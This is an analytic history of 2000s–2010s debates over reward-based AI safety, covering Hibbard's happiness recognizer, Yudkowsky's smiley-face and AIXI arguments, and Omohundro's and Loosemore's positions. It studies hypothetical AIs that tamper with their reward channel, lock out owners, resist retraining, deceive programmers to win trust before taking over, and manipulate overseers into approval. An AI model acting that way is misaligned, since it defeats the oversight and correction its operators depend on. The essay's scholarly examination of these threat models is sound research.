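By 2004 Hibbard wanted the recognizer to keep learning rather than stay fixed. He argued that this would be safer because the world was changing, especially under the influence of machine intelligence. In his new design, one set of processes learns to recognize humans and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognizes. Another set learns how to act in the world, reinforced by happiness as the first set defines it at the time.

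He gave heavy weight to long-term happiness and more weight to unhappiness than to happiness. He also suggested counting people as maximally unhappy after they die. If the lowest score is 0, the death of the unhappiest member of the group of ten would then lower the average from 7.4 to 7.2.

Hibbard did not address a difficulty that arises if the acting processes plan. Suppose people would object to a plan, and their objections would retrain the recognizer. A planner that scores the future by its present recognizer has a reason to prevent the retraining. If it instead scores each later day by the recognizer it will have by then, it has a reason to bring about whichever recognizer is easiest to satisfy. A bare policy-gradient learner has neither reason, because it does not foresee the retraining.

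The recognizing processes must also determine whose agreement counts. If they classified a mannequin as human, its recorded approval would count as agreement.

In the 2005 paper, Hibbard addressed the objection about mannequins, which he called smiling dolls. He said the objection assumes that humans can recognize people and their happiness more accurately than superintelligent machines will, and he called that assumption absurd.

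### Smiley faces, tanks and two datasets, June 2006

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan and asked whether a superintelligence built that way would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He also compared the plan with an army project to detect tanks.

Yudkowsky told the tank story at more length in *Magical Categories* (2008). Researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of the photographs, and it sorted the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky never traced the story to a source and called it a parable that might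 not be true. The story illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how often it happens.

Hibbard protested on 5 June that he had never proposed using the kind of network the army used. He wrote that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than a human, and that tiny pictures would certainly not fool it. He also asked Yudkowsky to criticize the 2004 version.

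Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard that the problem is general to supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. Given the same photographs, even a network the size of a galaxy would also have learned to detect the weather. The AI does not look over its code and reject it if it does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." A young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody teaches it that they are not smiles, and by the time it can make them, it is too powerful to correct. Yudkowsky said he would have preferred to use Hutter's AIXI as his example, but introducing it would have taken too much space. He saw no relevant difference between the 2001 and 2004 proposals.

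The next day Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was claiming that reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence, or that it could succeed at intelligence but must fail at friendliness. In Hibbard's view, the tank network was a failure of intelligence, and the smiley-face story assumed a machine intelligent enough to shape the galaxy but too stupid to recognize a human. He asked for a stronger test case, a machine that recognizes people and their emotions as well as any human, keeps relearning how to do so, and understands what makes each person happy in the long term.

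Yudkowsky made his best argument in his answer to Hibbard on 12 June. He said he was discussing a failure of friendliness, and he distinguished between discriminating two images and classifying them. Any computer can tell a smiley face from a human smile, since the two images contain different pixels. But nothing in an image determines which class it belongs to, so being able to tell two images apart is not enough to put them in different classes.

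He illustrated this with two sets of data. The AI first learns from three human smiles labeled "plus" and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car labeled "minus". Later, as a superintelligence, it encounters eighteen new items, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. At least two rules fit all fifteen training examples.

| Item | In the training data? | Rule: human smiles | Rule: anything smile-shaped |
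|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | Yes | Plus | Plus |
| Dogs, cats and boats | Yes | Minus | Minus |
| Galaxies and nanofactories | No | Minus | Minus |
| Smiley faces | No | Minus | Plus |

The programmers want the AI to learn the rule about human smiles, but it could score perfectly on the training data without having learned that rule. More computing power would not help, because the missing information is about what the programmers meant.

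Hibbard gave his best reply on 15 June. He argued that people understand one another because they largely agree on how to classify things, and nearly everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human. If agreement with humans reinforces a machine's classifications, a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as humans do. It might differ from some people on ambiguous cases, but not where people clearly agree.

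### A failure of intelligence or of friendliness?

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) publicly repeated his charge that Yudkowsky's scenario rested on contradictory assumptions, and wrote that even simple networks can learn to tell smiley faces from human faces. But he also described reinforcement learning there as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. Given that separation, a machine can have excellent means and a badly defined motive. The 2001 plan made this quite possible, because relatively simple machines would learn to recognize happiness before engineers hard-wired the result into a superintelligence. The superintelligence's world model could go on improving while the recognizer stayed the same, so it could correctly predict that humans would not call a smiley face happy and still score it as happy.

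The answer about simple networks also depends on someone supplying the right examples. A network can learn to reject smiley faces if someone shows it smiley faces labeled "minus", but Yudkowsky worried about items that nobody thought to include among the examples.

Hibbard's argument from human agreement is more relevant to the 2004 design, in which people go on correcting the recognizer. If the machine makes one smiley face and people reject it, the recognizer can learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky replied that he expected the mistake to appear only once the machine was too powerful for correction to matter, which depends on his assumption of a sudden rise to superintelligence. He also argued that the machine would have to classify agreement as well as happiness. Tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement. That is possible, but it would require a separate error, and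 frequent correction gives the machine many more examples for learning what agreement is.

Humans may also agree for reasons that don't apply to a machine. The 2004 paper itself, following the AI researcher Eric Baum, says evolution gave human brains prior biases about the world that make their learning more efficient. People who start with similar biases can learn the same rule from a few examples. A machine with different biases might need far more examples, or might learn a different rule that fits the same ones.

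Robin Lee Powell, a subscriber to SL4, separated knowledge from motive more directly. On 7 June he objected that Hibbard's machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that hardly anybody would recognize this as long-term life satisfaction, and that the machine would share this view. He asked why it would do something to people that even Powell could see they wouldn't want. Powell said that he cared what people say they want, whereas the machine cared only about what makes them happy. Hibbard replied that the machine would take into account what people say, because it is an important part of how they express their emotions. Hibbard's reply works if the recognizer gives enough weight to what people say before the operation. If it gives more weight to how they behave afterwards, a planner could expect their objections to disappear.

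### *Magical Categories*, 2008

In 2008 Yudkowsky restated the case for readers who had not followed the emails. He added frowns to the training data as examples of unhappiness, and both rules still fitted. He also showed how many other rules there are. There are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side, and the number of ways to sort them into plus and minus is 2 raised to that number. For a smaller example, there are 16 possible images of two pixels by two, and 65,536 ways to sort them. Labels for ten of the images still leave 64 ways to sort the rest.

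The learner's choice of rule depends on its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some rules over others, but the correct rule depends on what people want from the learner. Yudkowsky wrote that the difference between a smiley face and a smile is obvious to Hibbard because he knows what he wants his AI to do. Someone sorting works of art might find it just as obvious that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though it is a painting.

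Some cases also raise questions that the people who labelled the examples never had to consider. Yudkowsky mentioned Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support was the subject of a long legal battle. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off her life support would be murder. Hibbard could fairly have replied that people disagree about Schiavo too, and that he had claimed only that machines would match human judgments where people agree.

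The essay's title refers to the mistake of expecting a simple word such as "good" or "happy" to convey everything its user means by it. Yudkowsky described Friendly AI as a problem of communicating the boundaries of categories that no set of examples fully specifies. He mocked the idea that one could finish the job by training a network on good and bad things and hooking "that up to an expected utility maximizer".

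Near the end, Yudkowsky assumed for the sake of argument that Hibbard had a perfect recognizer of human smiles. The AI would seem to work while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it had its own nanotechnology, it would take a human face, wire it into a permanent smile and make copies. In this example the AI classifies every face exactly as Hibbard would, and the mistake is to treat smiles as what is worth having. A commenter added that such an AI would gain very little from the programmers' own smiles, and would behave well early on mainly to win their trust until it could make smiles for itself.

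### What would make the smiley faces?

The network in the tank story sorts photographs, and it errs because the rule it learned generalizes poorly to new ones. This kind of error can occur without planning or reward. The argument about the two datasets also concerns how a classifier treats cases it has not seen, so it could apply to the recognizer in any of Hibbard's designs.

But a classifier that wrongly accepts smiley faces does not fill a galaxy with them unless something makes them, and the 2006 emails are vague about what would. When Yudkowsky wrote to Hibbard that vast numbers of smiley faces would outweigh the programmers' "frantic frowns", he could have meant conflicting rewards for a system that was still learning, or a planner's total score. The essay is clearer because it describes an expected utility maximizer, which is a planner.

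A planner that fills the galaxy with smiley faces is pursuing things in the world that fit a badly drawn definition, and it could do this without a reward channel. An agent that wanted only a high number from its recognizer could alter the recognizer's output and never make a face. Hibbard's later remedy of calculating utility from a model of the world would stop an agent from faking its observations, but the agent would still make smiley faces if they matched its description of happiness.

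Suppose instead that a household robot with the faulty recognizer is a bare policy-gradient learner, which learns only from reward. If it came across a sheet of smiley stickers, it could turn a few chance rewards into a habit, like the ten-day learner, and might end up covering the house with stickers. It could not invent a molecular factory this way, because it would have to complete every step of building one by chance before the first smiley face brought any reward.

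## Whether AIXI could stand for real designs, 2003 to 2012

Hibbard never gave an algorithm for his happiness machine, so he could answer an objection by describing another part of it. Yudkowsky complained about this to Goertzel on the AGI mailing list in 2003. He wrote that when he tried to explain why reinforcement alone would not make an AI friendly, Hibbard accused him of ignoring temporal credit assignment. Yudkowsky wanted a test case that nobody could add parts to during an argument, and AIXI qualified because Hutter's equation defines it completely.

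### The practice loss

Goertzel was building Novamente, a system he hoped would reach general intelligence. He expected to learn about machine morality by raising a young AI, reinforcing its good behaviour and studying how it turned out. He was unsure whether this would be enough, and thought that experiments might one day show he needed a systematic theory first.

Yudkowsky replied that people might learn nothing from the experiments until it was too late. He imagined a programmer who believes that morality is rational self-interest and that an AI's intelligence can grow only at a steady pace. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI, tells it that cooperating is in its interest, and punishes it when it doesn't cooperate. The AI cooperates, as the programmer predicted. Later it works out that cooperating will stop being in its interest once it is much smarter than people, and that it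 can reach that point quickly. It tells the programmer a reassuring story about a shared economy. It also offers to design a better antibiotic if it may experiment with proteins, and a year later it has turned the solar system into computer hardware.

Yudkowsky's argument has four premises:

1. Some errors in an AI's design stay hidden during development, because the AI behaves as its makers expect until it is too powerful to correct.
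2. The makers therefore have to find these errors by analysing the design.
3. AIXI is fully defined, so anyone can work out what a training strategy would do to it, and the strategy's author cannot escape the result by promising extra features.
4. Someone who knows how to build a safe feature into one system can see whether AIXI has that feature.

If Goertzel's strategy would wipe out humanity when practised on AIXI, and he failed to notice, then by this argument he could not yet judge Novamente either. Yudkowsky called such a miss a "practice loss" and said he had had one himself. He asked Goertzel to accept that he was not ready to build an AI smarter than humans, but did not ask him to stop working on Novamente.

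Goertzel answered that he had not thought very hard about AIXI, since he was typing between other jobs and had to leave for a funding meeting. He argued that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments was weak evidence of what his whole team would notice about Novamente, which they understood far more deeply. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is no less dangerous when it comes from a lack of time.

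Goertzel knew what AIXI was. *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a page of list messages on Hutter's website, includes his explanation from November 2002 that AIXItl has to try every program up to a certain length before it finds the best one. He found the theory exciting but thought this was a poor way to build a real system. Another message on the page gives a much lower estimate of the computation needed, perhaps low enough for human-level AI on ordinary chips. Nobody has to run AIXI to take Yudkowsky's test, so the test does not depend on which estimate was right.

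### What a failure on AIXI would show

Suppose the makers of the ten-day machine reward it for kindness, one point a day, and it cannot get at its reward channel until day six. For five days it is kind. A planning reward maximizer would behave the same way as a machine that valued kindness, so its makers might conclude that it has come to value kindness, and their observations give them no warning that it might tamper. On day six it has five days left. Kindness will bring 5 more points. Tampering will bring 40 if it works and 4 if it doesn't, so the machine tampers if it puts the chance of success above 1/36, or about 3 per cent.

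A REINFORCE learner that had received the same rewards would probably stay kind on day six, because training would have made kindness more probable and the learner does not predict what tampering would bring. It might still discover tampering by chance later. Rewarding kindness can therefore fail with AIXI but work, at least for a while, with a different kind of system. A failure with AIXI would not show that Novamente was dangerous unless Novamente chose its actions in a similar way.

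But Yudkowsky's argument was about Goertzel's judgment, so it did not depend on Novamente resembling AIXI. Goertzel could have passed Yudkowsky's test by saying that AIXI would seize its reward channel and naming the part of Novamente that would prevent this. He said that his system was different and that he understood it better, but he left Yudkowsky's question open by not saying which difference mattered.

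The fourth premise is the weakest. A mechanic may know from years of repairs how one engine fails and still be unable to analyse an idealized engine on paper. Some of Goertzel's knowledge of Novamente was probably of this practical kind. It would also be unfair to hold a quick reply against him, and a proper test would have given him a week. Passing the test would not have proved much either. AIXI's fault is unusually easy to find because reward is the only quantity its equation adds up, whereas a large trained network has no such equation to read.

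The first premise also covers two kinds of hidden error. Yudkowsky's selfish AI understands its programmer's mistake and exploits it, which only a planner could do. The network that learned to detect cloudy weather instead of tanks also looked fine in its makers' tests, but it had no plan to exploit its error. A designer who practised only on AIXI would get good at finding the first kind of error.

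Yudkowsky also made a much stronger claim, that nobody could get an AI's morality right by accident. He admitted that this rested on an unwritten theory that would take a book to explain. He asked Goertzel to give it some weight anyway, arguing that his checkable claims showed expertise. One of those claims was that he had found a fair, physically possible problem that people can solve and AIXItl cannot. Shane Legg, an AI researcher on the list, guessed that it involved asking AIXItl to judge mathematical statements that are true but unprovable within a given system. Yudkowsky said it did not, because after losing reward for a wrong answer or two, AIXItl would learn whatever rule the examiner was using to mark statements true. A fully defined example is useful because it allows exchanges like this, in which Legg could make a specific guess and Yudkowsky could say why it failed. Such exchanges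 are evidence that Yudkowsky could analyse AIXI, but not that his unwritten theory was correct.

### What Hutter denied saying

Yudkowsky used the same test in 2012, when he replied to criticism of the Singularity Institute by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He described a Friendly AI programmer as someone who can see from AIXI's equations that the agent will try to control its reward channel. Such a person would also see that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head, because the equations treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on. He then praised Hutter as a rare researcher who had defined his AI precisely enough to realize, after some discussion with institute staff, that it would kill its users and seize its reward button.

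A LessWrong user who knew Hutter slightly asked him about this. Hutter wrote back, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." The user also asked Carl Shulman, a researcher who had made a similar remark. Shulman remembered overhearing part of a conversation at a Singularity Summit in which Jürgen Schmidhuber, not Hutter, first resisted Yudkowsky's point and later agreed. Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist who had worked with Hutter.

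Yudkowsky told the user to publish the denial. He suggested that Hutter had a habit of talking himself out of conclusions and needing to be convinced again, and that people tend to believe they have always held their present views. He conceded that he might have misremembered the conversation himself, and proposed that the two of them start over with a recorded discussion. He did claim a fairly strong memory of Hutter responding to the worry by inventing a version of AIXI that discounts future reward so steeply that it would sit in its box pressing its button, as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds.

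The ten-day machine shows how steep discounting could have this effect. Suppose it has tampered successfully on day one, and its owner will repair the channel at the end of day three. If it locks the owner out, it loses 10 points on day two and gains 9 on each of the last seven days, a total gain of 63. But if it halves the value of a reward for every day of delay, those 63 points are worth only about 4.5 to it on day two, less than the 10 it would lose. It therefore leaves the owner alone and collects the higher reward until the repair. It would still have tampered on day one, since it lost only one point by doing so and its reward rose the next day.

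Nobody produced a record of the conversation, so the dispute over what Hutter said remains unsettled. The remark is stronger than his published view, which was that a clever agent might manipulate or threaten its teachers but that AIXI would probably not hack its own reward. The remark also combines two predictions that need different support. AIXI will seize the button if its surviving programs give that plan the highest expected reward, and even a small chance of success can be enough. It will kill people only if those programs also predict that people would interfere with the reward, and that killing them would yield more reward than deceiving them or shutting them out. The equation permits this but does not entail it. One sceptic on LessWrong said he would take the institute seriously if it showed mathematically that AIXI would "go evil". Another commenter pointed out that no one had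 proved what an AIXI built into the physical world would do.

### Omohundro's drives need foresight

AIXI was a useful test because it was precise, but the institute and its allies also wanted conclusions about machines that somebody might build. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that certain tendencies will appear in advanced AI of any design unless designers explicitly counteract them. In his example, a chess robot will resist being unplugged because it can't play chess when it is off, and it will copy itself to other machines and take resources for the same reason. The robot cares about games of chess, and the argument needs no reward signal.

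Omohundro said in his talk that it did not matter whether engineers built a system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, as long as it tried to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The goal might at first be implicit in a complicated algorithm. But a system that could predict the effects of its actions would foresee that later versions of itself would want to change their own code, and it would write down its present goal clearly so that those changes served that goal. He thought barriers to self-modification would not work for long, because a system with an artificial revulsion against changing its own code could build another machine to do the forbidden calculations.

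Omohundro supported the argument with a theorem from economics, that an agent can waste resources unless it behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. The theorem concerns behaviour, so by itself it supports only the claim that a goal predicts what the agent does. To reach the claim that the agent represents a goal, Omohundro assumed that the system can examine itself, foresee the losses and rewrite its code to prevent them. The table-based heating controller may waste gas every winter, but it can't notice the waste or change its table entries. A bare policy-gradient learner does change, but a training program makes the changes without evaluating what goal they serve. The phrase "any design" therefore covers only designs that already plan and can modify themselves.

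*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment on LessWrong, tested Omohundro's thesis on people. People have goals and foresight, yet they are not expected utility maximizers, and some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. The assessment concluded that the thesis needs more assumptions. Omohundro could fairly answer that people cannot rewrite their own brains, but they also leave much easier improvements untried. Foresight and a goal are therefore not enough to guarantee the drives.

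### Muehlhauser and Helm exclude reward maximizers

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) made the institute's case in a scholarly book, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. In a footnote, they explained that they meant a future machine with a utility function that assigns value to states of the world, not the reinforcement learners of the day, which they thought aim only to maximize expected reward. They thought such a learner might wirehead, and might never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware.

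Their main illustration is a "Golem Genie", which will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles its owner then gives it, throughout the universe and forever. It has enormous power and takes every instruction literally. If told to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with the smallest possible minds, each repeating its most pleasant experience. If told to minimize human suffering, it kills everyone painlessly.

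In one of their cases, designers define pleasure as anything that works as a reward signal, in a brain or a computer. The machine then builds trillions of tiny minds and drives up the reward signal in each. The rewards belong to other minds, so the machine isn't wireheading. It produces them because its utility function counts them, just as another machine might make paperclips.

The footnote makes AIXI a poor model for the chapter's argument, because AIXI ranks futures by a signal it receives, while the Golem Genie ranks them by what happens. Both plan, and the chapter's warnings come from planning with a badly chosen target. The footnote's claim about existing learners is also too broad. A policy-gradient learner is selected for maximum expected reward, but it may not represent any goal, in which case its design gives it no reason to wirehead.

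Goertzel later overlooked the distinction between utility and reward. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) wrote that Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom view intelligent systems as "reward-maximizers" and mistake the dangers of one approach for dangers of AI in general. His example was a machine whose goal system rewards it for covering the universe in paperclips. Muehlhauser and Helm had used "utility" for that kind of goal to separate it from reward. Goertzel was still partly right, because a machine that plans toward an explicit utility function is also only one kind of design.

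### Arel's reward seeker and Rapaport's reply

One chapter in the same book did predict danger from reward itself. Its abstract, *Reward-Driven Learning and the Threat of an Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence Singularity* (Arel, 2011), proposed a route to human-level AI that combined deep learning, to interpret the large volume of sensory data, with reinforcement learning, to make decisions. Itamar Arel, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, described the reinforcement learner as an agent that maps situations to actions "with the goal of maximizing its expected future rewards". He thought one could argue that conflict between a machine built this way and the human race was inescapable if people allowed the machine to evolve.

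William Rapaport, an American philosopher and computer scientist, quoted Arel's reasoning in a reply published in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). Arel's agent seeks positive surprises, meaning more reward than it expected. Once a bonus arrives regularly, the agent comes to expect it and gets less satisfaction from it. The agent must therefore always strive for more, which Arel thought would inevitably endanger humanity.

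Suppose the agent always expects the reward it received the day before. If the reward rises from 10 to 11 to 12 on successive days, each rise is a surprise of 1, while a steady 12 brings no surprise. Over any stretch of days, total surprise equals the last reward minus the reward just before the first day. If the agent starts from a reward of 1 and its channel cannot show more than 10, its total surprise can never exceed 9 however long it runs, so its striving is endless only if reward has no ceiling.

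Surprise also has a different role in an actual learner. In REINFORCE with a baseline, or in an actor-critic method, the difference between actual and expected reward determines how far the parameters move. When every reward is exactly as expected, the parameters don't change. Arel instead describes a planner that predicts its own surprises and acts to increase them. Combining deep learning with reinforcement learning need not produce such a planner.

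In his reply, "Can't we just talk?", Rapaport accepted for the sake of argument that the machine seeks its own wellbeing without limit, and pointed out that humans do much the same. He argued that people sometimes endanger humanity, but have found ways to reduce the danger and could give those methods to machines. Arel had suggested educating the machine or limiting its mental capacity. Rapaport thought limits unnecessary, because anything with general intelligence must understand language and reason explicitly, and people can negotiate with anything that does both.

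The ten-day machine shows when negotiation would work. It tampered on day one and is deciding whether to spend day two trying to lock its owner out. Success would bring 80 points. If the attempt failed, the owner would repair the channel at once, and the machine would get only 8 points from work. The owner offers it 5 points on each of the nine remaining days, or 45 in total, if it leaves the channel alone. The machine does better to accept unless it thinks the lockout has more than about a 51 per cent chance of success. If it is certain of success, the owner would have to offer more than 80. Negotiation lets the owner make an offer but does not change the machine's goal, and a more powerful machine would require a larger offer.

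### Goertzel's partly explicit goals

Goertzel's own designs were neither reward maximizers nor Golem Genies. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (Goertzel, 2010), he wanted to learn about machine ethics from artificial toddlers, and he was trying to build one with OpenCog, an open-source system that grew out of Novamente. He expected to teach it human values through experience, because people know those values largely through habit and empathy and could not write them down as a precise goal. He also had a design called GOLEM (unrelated to the genie), which needed far too much computing power to build. Despite his doubts about proofs of safety, he thought it came closer to a provably safe AI than anything the institute had published.

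In his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel suspected that nobody could build a superintelligence that wants to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He reasoned that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real system would also rely on implicit processes that interact with the world. Those processes might pull it away from some goals and towards others, and he thought it would abandon the Mickey Mouse goal. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and said that the institute had none for the opposite view.

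He has a good point about how much computation planning takes. Even the small AIXI approximation that learned Pac-Man had to sample hundreds of futures to look four moves ahead. A machine in a complicated world could not plan everything it does. But even if it relies on habits for most actions, its remaining planning need not drift towards sensible goals. It could drift towards worse ones, or the machine could use that planning to keep its habits in line with its goal.

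He also rejected Omohundro's drives, arguing that the case for them is evolutionary and applies only to a population of separate AIs that compete for resources. This overlooks Omohundro's point that competition removes only the weaknesses that rivals currently exploit, and that a self-improving AI would look for the others by itself. A single AI with no rivals could do this.

When institute supporters told Goertzel that a mind drawn at random would almost certainly be unfriendly, he replied that nobody was proposing to draw one at random. He would build a mind with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like structure, but more inclined than a human to act rationally on its goals, and then raise it with care. His reply answers the point about random minds, but the design he described is partly a planner. The more rationally it acted on its goals, the more Omohundro's reasoning would apply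 to it, and the more would depend on whether the friendly-looking goals were right.

Goertzel had even considered AIXI as an ideal that real minds approach as they grow. Two months after the Scary Idea essay, he wrote on his blog that a mind with scarce resources needs specialized techniques, whereas one with more resources can rely more on searching through the possibilities. He wasn't sure this view of AIXI was the best one. If it is right, we can learn little from AIXI about an artificial toddler, but rather more about the superintelligence that the toddler might become.

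Muehlhauser said he would build an accurate model of the world from computable approximations of AIXI's ideal methods, and agreed that no real machine could use the ideals themselves. He conceded that the institute had never published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea. A commenter under the dialogue thought that LessWrong's regulars imagined something close to AIXI, while Goertzel imagined something between AIXI and a copy of a human brain. The commenter advised each side to start from the kind of AI the other had in mind.

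### Loosemore's many weak constraints

Loosemore's main objection in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* was that Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser all assume one kind of design, which he called a Canonical Logical AI. Such a machine stores statements about the world in symbols with clear meanings, derives further statements by logic, and picks actions to maximize an explicit expected utility. His alternative was a "swarm relaxation" system, in which many small elements keep adjusting to one another to satisfy many weak constraints, and no part calculates a utility. Nobody had built a complete one, but he considered human beings to be existing examples.

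Suppose a household robot considers sedating the family to keep everyone calm. If its utility function measures only calm, sedation scores highest. If the robot instead has fifty equally strong constraints drawn from ordinary family life, sedation might satisfy five of them and violate thirty. One badly specified constraint would make little difference. This is an advantage over a single explicit goal, provided that the constraints don't share the same mistake.

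The contrast with utility is less sharp than Loosemore made it. In some simple constraint networks, where any two elements influence each other equally, every adjustment reduces the total constraint violation or leaves it unchanged. An observer could describe such a network as minimizing that total, though nothing inside it computes it. A constraint network can also plan, if it evaluates predicted futures against its constraints, and its safety then depends on what those constraints favour.

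Loosemore also argued that the machines in the frightening stories contradict themselves. In his view, a superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong, yet in the stories it drugs everyone to make them happy and ignores its programmers when they tell it that the plan results from a design error. He concluded that it must believe itself infallible while knowing that it is not, and he read the Golem Genie's literalness as a plain expression of its belief in its own infallibility.

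The contradiction disappears once we separate a planner's beliefs from the standard it uses to rank outcomes. A planner can doubt every forecast it makes and still score the forecasts by one fixed quantity. If its programmers say they meant something else, it may believe them without changing how it scores. A commenter on the essay made this point with the example of a machine that maximizes a quantity labelled B001 and discovers that its makers would have preferred B002. Loosemore's argument does apply to a machine that treats its goal as an uncertain guess about what people want, a design the Singularity Institute had recommended in 2001.

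Loosemore's argument about checking with the programmers was stronger. Yudkowsky had worried that an AI which must satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approve of everything. Loosemore asked why the AI would not have to consult them first. He is right if the programmers must agree to every plan before it goes ahead, because rewiring them is also a plan. Yudkowsky's worry applies to an AI that scores futures by how satisfied the programmers will be. Even an AI that needs their agreement beforehand, if it is a planner, has a reason to word its question so that they say yes.

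| Author | Text | Kind of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | *The Basic AI Drives* | A planner that can rewrite itself and makes its utility function explicit |
| Goertzel | The Scary Idea essay | An artificial toddler that learns human values from experience |
| Muehlhauser and Helm | *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* | A planner with a utility function over states of the world, not over reward |
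| Arel | Chapter on reward-driven AI | A reward seeker that strives for more than it expects |
| Rapaport | Reply to Arel | A language user that reasons explicitly and seeks its own wellbeing |
| Goertzel | Dialogue with Muehlhauser | A system with some explicit goals and many implicit processes |
| Loosemore | *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* | Many weak constraints and no explicit utility |

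### The charge of falling back on reinforcement learning

None of these texts is about a bare policy-gradient learner. Loosemore nevertheless came to believe that reinforcement learning was the hidden assumption behind all the frightening scenarios. In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* he recalled proposing easy remedies for Omohundro's drives, such as a top-level goal that forbids the machine to let the pursuit of power override its other goals. Each time, he said, the people defending the scenario replied that the AI might develop through reinforcement learning, in which case no programmer would be there to write the top-level goal.

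The published record does not fit Loosemore's charge well. Omohundro's argument does not depend on reinforcement learning, and Muehlhauser and Helm expressly set reinforcement learning aside. Arel relied on it from the start, so he did not fall back on it under pressure. But Loosemore was reporting conversations, which the published texts cannot refute, and his complaint has some force. A defender who switches from a machine with written goals to one shaped by training can no longer take the goals for granted. He or she has to show that training would produce a planner, and what it would plan for.

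His remedy was harder to carry out than he thought. A commenter asked how one would tell a chess program to limit its power. Would using the queen count as too much power, or would taking the opponent's pieces? A programmer has to turn "power" into something a machine can measure, which is the same difficulty Yudkowsky had raised about "happiness".

Loosemore and his critics also meant different things by reinforcement learning. He took his picture from behaviourist psychology, in which a rat presses a lever by chance, food arrives, and the link between the two grows stronger without the rat thinking about anything. The commenter replied that the simplest version is an algorithm that predicts future reward and takes the action that leads to the most. Loosemore was therefore attacking a reward-shaped learner without foresight, and showing that such a learner could never outwit humanity would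 not answer a warning about a system that chooses actions by predicted reward.

Loosemore also argued that reinforcement learning could never scale up. He estimated that learning to balance a stick takes a hobbyist's circuit board, while learning to cook a meal would take all the computing power in the local cluster of galaxies. That estimate looks much less plausible now that companies use descendants of REINFORCE to train language models in mathematics and programming. However, those models first learn from enormous amounts of text, and they already have much of their ability before the training with rewards begins. This partly supports Loosemore's narrower claim that when reinforcement learning seems to master something difficult, most of the success comes from other machinery.

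## Whether a reinforcement learner wants its reward, 2009 to 2014

Like Loosemore, Goertzel thought that reinforcement learning was a poor account of a mind. In a May 2009 blog post, *Reinforcement Learning: Some Limitations of the Paradigm*, he argued that people are not reinforcement learners and that systems that do seek reward are prone to wireheading. Tyler and Welch disagreed with him from opposite directions. LessWrong readers were still arguing in 2014 about whether a system that learns from reward comes to want reward.

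### Goertzel's pleasure button

Goertzel began with a thought experiment about a button that gives whoever presses it the ultimate orgasm but does ultimate harm to the rest of humanity (Welch 2009, *A Response to Ben Goertzel's blog post on Reinforcement Learning*). Goertzel's daughter said at once that she would not press it, but two male respondents said they would.

In the sentence that Tyler quoted, Goertzel defined reward-seeking as planning for a future that "in the future, you will consider to be good". Under this definition, the later self judges whether the future is good. Someone who has just pressed the button will be in bliss and will presumably rate the moment very highly, so a person who planned this way would press it. They would also accept any brain operation that made them rate everything highly (wireheading).

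Goertzel's daughter judged the button by what she already cared about. Likewise, a heating controller that judges the future by its present formula gains nothing by replacing it with one that gives higher scores. If her answer was sincere, it is some evidence that not everybody plans for their own future reward. But it is not evidence of how she came to care about other people, which rewards in childhood may well have taught her to do. Her refusal therefore counts against her being a reinforcement learner only if the term means an agent that plans for reward.

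### Tyler's gold collector

Tyler's broader definition of a reinforcement learner included human brains. He cited people who turn down highly rewarding drugs as proof that such a learner need not wirehead. Welch answered that drugs are a poor test because they are expensive and wear off. If a day of getting high is worth 50 points and each of the next 30 days takes away 3, the total is −40, so a planner that cared only about reward would refuse too.

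Tyler's main example was an agent that collects gold and receives a reward whenever it finds some. It could conclude that its goal is to find gold or to get reward, and as long as the two always come together, its experience favours neither conclusion. Yudkowsky's two datasets posed the same problem, since two rules fitted every training example. He worried that the AI would learn the wrong rule, whereas Tyler hoped that designers could ensure it learned the right one. An agent that settled on gold would see wireheading as a terrible way to reach its goal. But if it took a lot of drugs, it might notice that reward can come without gold and decide that it preferred drugs.

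To prevent this, Tyler proposed giving the agent a built-in belief, with a probability of exactly 1, that its purpose is gold. Suppose the agent examines its own circuits and finds a reward counter, which is 1,000 times more likely if its purpose is reward than if it is gold. By Bayes's rule, an agent that was 99.9 per cent sure of gold would then be only about 50 per cent sure, but no evidence can lower a probability of 1. Tyler imagined the agent with the built-in belief dismissing the counter as an illusion created by the devil, and compared it to intelligent people with unshakeable religious faith.

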